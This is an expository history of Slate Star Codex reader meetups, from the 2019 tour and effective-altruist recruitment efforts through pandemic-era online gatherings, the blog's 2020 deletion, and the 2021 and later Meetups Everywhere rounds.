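Another reader thought groups should meet more often. He said that when his local group went from one meeting a week to two, one for discussion and one for a casual meal, its size and sense of community grew quickly, and half a dozen members had remarked on it. Someone replied that even churches struggle to get people out twice a week, and that groups should aim instead for a consistent schedule and enough people. The first reader agreed that attendance mattered, since people had stayed away before for fear of finding only one or two others there.

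Alexander also noticed that the ratio of women to men was almost twice as high among organisers as among the blog's readers. When he asked for a volunteer in a city without a group, the person who agreed was usually a woman. If the readership was still about 90% male, women made up less than a fifth of organisers. He speculated that the community was short of "social initiative" and that its women had more of it.

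An experienced organiser offered a more practical explanation in the comments: people who enjoy arranging social events often think it presumptuous to put themselves in charge, but are delighted to be asked. Another commenter suspected that a woman's name attracted guests. His city's meetup had drawn one person in its first year, eleven when a woman organised it and five when a man did, and he could think of no other difference in the announcements. But someone replied that the woman had used a pseudonym that didn't look like a person's name.

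### The effective altruists on the tour

Before the tour, Alexander told readers that people from "various rationalist organizations" might join him for part of it to get to know the community outside the Bay Area. Buck Shlegeris and a few other Bay Area effective altruists were among those who did. Shlegeris did technical research and recruitment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. His group spent five days on the East Coast.

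Shlegeris set out their aims in *EA residencies as outreach activity* (2019). They wanted to meet promising people at the SSC meetups and move them into effective altruism's "recruiting pipeline". They also planned to visit student groups, where a few hours with someone who worked on AI safety might help people who were excited about the subject but knew little about it. Finally, they planned to visit effective altruists who were doing doctorates or earning money to donate and might be ready for higher-impact work within a year or so.

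He thought these conversations had to happen in person because many of the movement's arguments were badly written up or not written up at all. When intelligent people rejected his less conventional beliefs, such as the importance of the risk AI poses to humanity's survival, they often had a true objection that the arguments they had read did not address. An essay that answered every possible objection would be far too long, but in conversation he could address the one that mattered to the other person.

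His only comment on the results was that his predictions had mostly matched his impressions of what happened. He did not say how many people the group had met or whether any of them had changed their plans, so his account is much better evidence of the visitors' aims than of their success. At least one reader of Alexander's retrospective was uneasy about combining the rationalist community with effective altruism at all.

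Shlegeris concluded that a tour was an inefficient way to do this, because the group had spent less than 24 hours in each city and missed anyone who was busy that day. He proposed "residencies", in which someone from the movement would do their usual job from another city for perhaps a month and meet people in the evenings. A visitor could choose the best twenty hours out of ten days, have more conversations per trip, and see some people twice.

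The drawbacks he listed included worse sleep, less efficient work and time away from home. He also quoted a warning from Neel Nanda, a Cambridge student, that an outsider from a more established community could seem patronising or arrogant. He advised visitors to make clear that they spoke only for themselves. Two others later tried a residency at the University of Pennsylvania. Kwa (2021), in *Penn EA residency takeaways*, estimated that they had put the university's effective altruism group about four months ahead in three weeks.

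## The 2020 interruption and the return in 2021

In November 2019 Alexander expected to survey the organisers again the next year. By mid-March 2020 many of them were cancelling their meetups. *Meetups in the era of COVID-19*, a post for organisers in the LessWrong community, advised every group to stop meeting immediately, wherever it was, because containment had failed and the virus would probably soon reach cities that had so far escaped it. Anyone determined to carry on could use a spreadsheet that estimated the risk of a gathering from its size and the number of confirmed cases nearby. The post also asked organisers to make sure members had stocked up on food and medicine and had a plan in case someone at home fell ill.

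*All Bay Area EA events will be postponed until further notice* reported that local effective altruists had stopped meeting in person and were trying online events. San Francisco's LessWrong group, which had provided the city's listing in the 2018 round, was "likely cancelling" too.

### Meeting online

The March post came with a shared server on Discord, a chat service, where each group could have its own channel with its usual organiser as an administrator. London's organiser had already planned to use Google Hangouts that day because guests did not need to install anything. The call went well, but the group was leaning towards Discord for the next one. Another commenter thought a channel would be of lasting benefit because people could talk there between meetups.

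On ordinary video calls, as at the picnic tables on Alexander's tour, nobody could leave one conversation to join another. *Virtual Meetup* (Friedman, 2020) describes an attempt to get around this. Before the pandemic, Friedman had hosted twenty to forty readers at his San Jose house every month or two, from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. He now built a four-room house in Mozilla Hubs, a browser-based virtual world where voices get louder as people approach one another, so that several conversations could go on at once. One session peaked at about twenty people, and eight or ten were still there when he left after three hours. He began holding the meetups every Saturday, open to people anywhere in the world.

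*Anyone interested in an online LessWrong/SlateStarCodex meetup?* proposed a worldwide meetup using a format from LessWrong's group in Israel. Anyone could give a four-minute talk on any subject, and the audience then voted on whether to hear three more minutes. Enough people were interested for the meetup to go ahead.

Not every group went online. One organiser, writing under the listing *Slate Star Codex meetup*, counted more than fifty consecutive monthly meetups and said that members sat outdoors and well apart during the quarantine.

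### The removal of the blog

Alexander deleted Slate Star Codex on the evening of Monday 22 June 2020, according to the Washington Free Beacon. In the statement he left in its place, Alexander (2020) explained that a technology reporter from the *New York Times* was planning an article about the blog. He expected the article to be mostly positive and to mention that the blog had been ahead of others on some aspects of the coronavirus. But the reporter had discovered his surname and intended to print it.

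Alexander said he had received death threats, and that someone posing as a patient had once complained to his clinic. The reporter told him that the newspaper's policy was to use real names, according to The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow* (2020). A spokesperson for the newspaper would not discuss an unpublished article, but told The Desk that the newspaper's goal in reporting on influential figures was to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can". Four *Times* journalists later gave Alexander four different explanations of the policy.

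In *Still Alive*, his account on the new blog, he wrote that he mainly wanted to stop patients and employers from finding Slate Star Codex by searching for his name. He had once lost a job he badly wanted after an interviewer found an earlier blog. He was not trying to hide from his readers, since he had met hundreds of them in person the previous autumn. He admitted that his anonymity was probably not necessary to keep him alive, and he apologised to the newspaper for giving it so little warning before he deleted everything.

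The article did not appear that year. Alexander left his job, and in January 2021 he started Astral Codex Ten under his full name. The *Times* published its article the following month (UnHerd, 2021). In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander called it retaliation and answered four of its claims, none of them about the meetups.

### What organisers lost

The deletion removed 1,557 posts, including the three calls for organizers, the three times-and-places lists and their comment threads. Anyone who wanted the address or contact for a local group from the 2019 list had to look elsewhere. Alexander had kept a backup, so the loss was not necessarily permanent, but for the moment organizers could not reach readers who followed only the blog, the people the yearly lists had been best at bringing in.

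Organisers could still reach people who already came to meetups. LessWrong still had its map and event pages, and the mailing lists and Facebook groups did not depend on the blog. *Meetup Cookbook*, an undated guide by meetup organisers, describes announcing each meetup on LessWrong, a local mailing list, Facebook and a directory of SSC meetups. One of those organisers had written a program to post to all four at once. Readers could also still find each other on the blog's Reddit forum and in its Discord chat. *Slate Star Codex*, a page by Deku-shrub and Ruby on the AI Alignment Forum, a site connected to LessWrong, listed both in September 2020.

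The group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, carried on through both interruptions. *Cambridge Virtual LW/SSC Meetup* (2020), posted on LessWrong on 27 April, moved the May meetup to Google Hangouts. Ten days after the deletion, *Cambridge Virtual LW/SSC Meetup 2* (2020) announced the July meetup, also on Hangouts. The only change was that the organisers now wrote "Slate Star Codex (RIP)". They still used the phrase in *Cambridge Virtual LW/SSC Meetup 4* (2020), which announced the September meetup on 28 August.

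The old posts were back by early September, though the exact date is uncertain. Alexander was posting on the site again by then, and readers were complaining that the restored version had lost its sidebars and showed only one article per page. An archive page still linked to everything, so readers could find the 2019 list. While restoring the blog, Alexander had accidentally sent about three hundred emails to each of five thousand people.

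### Why there was no 2020 round

No call for organizers or worldwide list from 2020 has turned up, and later posts make it almost certain that there was none. When Alexander told prospective hosts in August 2021 how many people had come "last time", he gave the 2019 figures. *Munich SSC/LW Meetup November 2020* (2020) described a "new-ish" group that had formed during the last Meetups Everywhere. The group had met monthly since then and was now meeting on Discord because Germany was in lockdown.

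No round was under way when Alexander deleted the blog. He had opened the earlier rounds in late March 2017, late July 2018 and late August 2019, so if he had kept to the timing of the last two, he would not have called for hosts until at least a month after the deletion. Neither he nor Mingyuan is known to have announced any plans for a 2020 round. The closest he came was a remark about surveying the organisers again, which he could have done without holding another round.

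The pandemic alone would probably have prevented a round in 2020. Even in August 2021, when almost all the American readers who answered his surveys had been vaccinated, Alexander debated whether to hold one. A year earlier there were no vaccines for the public, and a round would have meant asking strangers to gather in more than a hundred cities, some under lockdown. He could have organised an outdoor or online round instead, since local groups were managing both, but this was much easier for hosts who already had a mailing list than for new ones.

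Without the pandemic, the deletion might only have delayed the round. Alexander had no working blog in July and August, but he could reach his readers again in early September, about the same time of year he had published the 2019 list. He said then that he was negotiating with Substack, a newsletter platform, and expected to resume writing between October and January. He promised that a postponed book review contest would still happen, but he did not mention meetups. He was also leaving his job and looking for ways to protect himself, which could have kept him from organising anything that autumn.

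Scott Alexander opened his new blog in January 2021 but waited seven months before calling for hosts. The delay suggests that the lack of a blog was not the main obstacle to a new round, though he may have been waiting for late summer, which had become the usual time for one.

### Outdoors, with vaccines

Alexander opened the next round in August 2021 with *(Outdoor, Careful) Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021). He asked that only vaccinated people attend, but acknowledged that he could not enforce this. Among his American readers who answered surveys, 97% were vaccinated, although people who answer surveys may also be more likely to get vaccinated. He recommended against meetups in Australia, and asked hosts elsewhere not to volunteer if meeting was illegal or "a terrible idea". He wanted the meetups outdoors, which people had preferred in 2019 anyway, but made an exception for Hong Kong, where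 only outdoor gatherings were banned.

Alexander also estimated the risk. According to MicroCovid, a website that calculates the chance of infection from everyday activities, a two-hour outdoor meeting of vaccinated people gave each of them between a 1 in 5,000 and a 1 in 2,500 chance of infection. He expected 500 to 1,000 people, which implies between 0.1 and 0.4 infections worldwide. With the 2019 turnout, the higher risk would still imply only about 0.6. For an individual, though, one meetup would use up one to two weeks of the risk that the site budgeted for a cautious person. Alexander told readers about this budget and left the decision to them. He later added a notice to the published list that someone at the Salt Lake City meetup might have had COVID.

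### From comments to a form

Alexander had taken offers to host in the comments for every earlier round on Slate Star Codex. In 2021 he used an online form with fields for the place, time, date and email address, as LessWrong had long done for its own events. He wrote that anyone who could fill in the form and show up had the minimum skill needed to host.

The form also asked volunteers how excited and qualified they were, so that he could choose between rivals without having them negotiate in public. He no longer gave every existing group priority, and might pass over a LessWrong or effective altruist group in favour of a meetup specifically for the blog, especially if the group was more interested in activism than in socialising. Among new hosts, he favoured those who wanted to start a permanent group.

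Hosting one meetup did not commit anyone to running more, but Alexander warned that other people would hesitate to organise one for fear of intruding on the host's role. He advised hosts who wanted to stop to bang on something at the meetup and ask loudly whether anyone wanted the job.

The form made it harder for volunteers to see who else had offered to host. In the comments on the 2021 call, one reader had to ask whether Zurich already had a host. Another hesitated over Orlando because someone was arranging a meetup in Tampa, and submitted the form only after a reminder that it was about to close. Volunteers could still coordinate in the comments, but an offer to host made there no longer counted. When Salt Lake City's organiser posted the details of a meetup that was too early for the list, Alexander asked for a later date or another form.

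Alexander also gave prospective hosts better numbers, linking to each city's 2019 attendance instead of the 2017 interest counts. A reader in a Texas university town noticed that Houston had drawn three people and Austin sixty, and considered just going to Austin.

### 170 cities, and then two rounds a year

*Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) lists meetups in 170 cities, 59 more than in 2019. One was Lusk, Wyoming, population 1,526. The host in Sofia was not sure Bulgaria had any other readers. Alexander planned to attend fifteen of the meetups, including eleven in Europe, which he had not visited on the 2019 tour.

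Mingyuan was still the coordinator. Hosts could now change their details in a shared spreadsheet, which readers were supposed to check on the day. This solved the problem that had kept Tampa's host from switching cafés in 2019. Toronto's host used the spreadsheet to move the meetup under a highway because of rain. LessWrong's staff created an event page and an account for every host, so guests could RSVP. The list also included an online meetup, with a speaker followed by general conversation.

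In 2022 the meetups grew to 205 cities, including Baghdad, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander has since moved to two rounds a year, and hosts still volunteer through a form. In *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, one of the later calls, he let hosts choose any date in September or October.

*Consider participating in ACX Meetups Everywhere*, which draws on interviews with many local organisers, reports that groups often started during one of these rounds because it was the first time enough people had come. Keeping a group going was harder. By 2021, Stockholm's had lasted several years and had just passed to a new organiser, and Salt Lake City's was meeting every second month, but others, like Brisbane's, came to depend on the rounds to meet at all.
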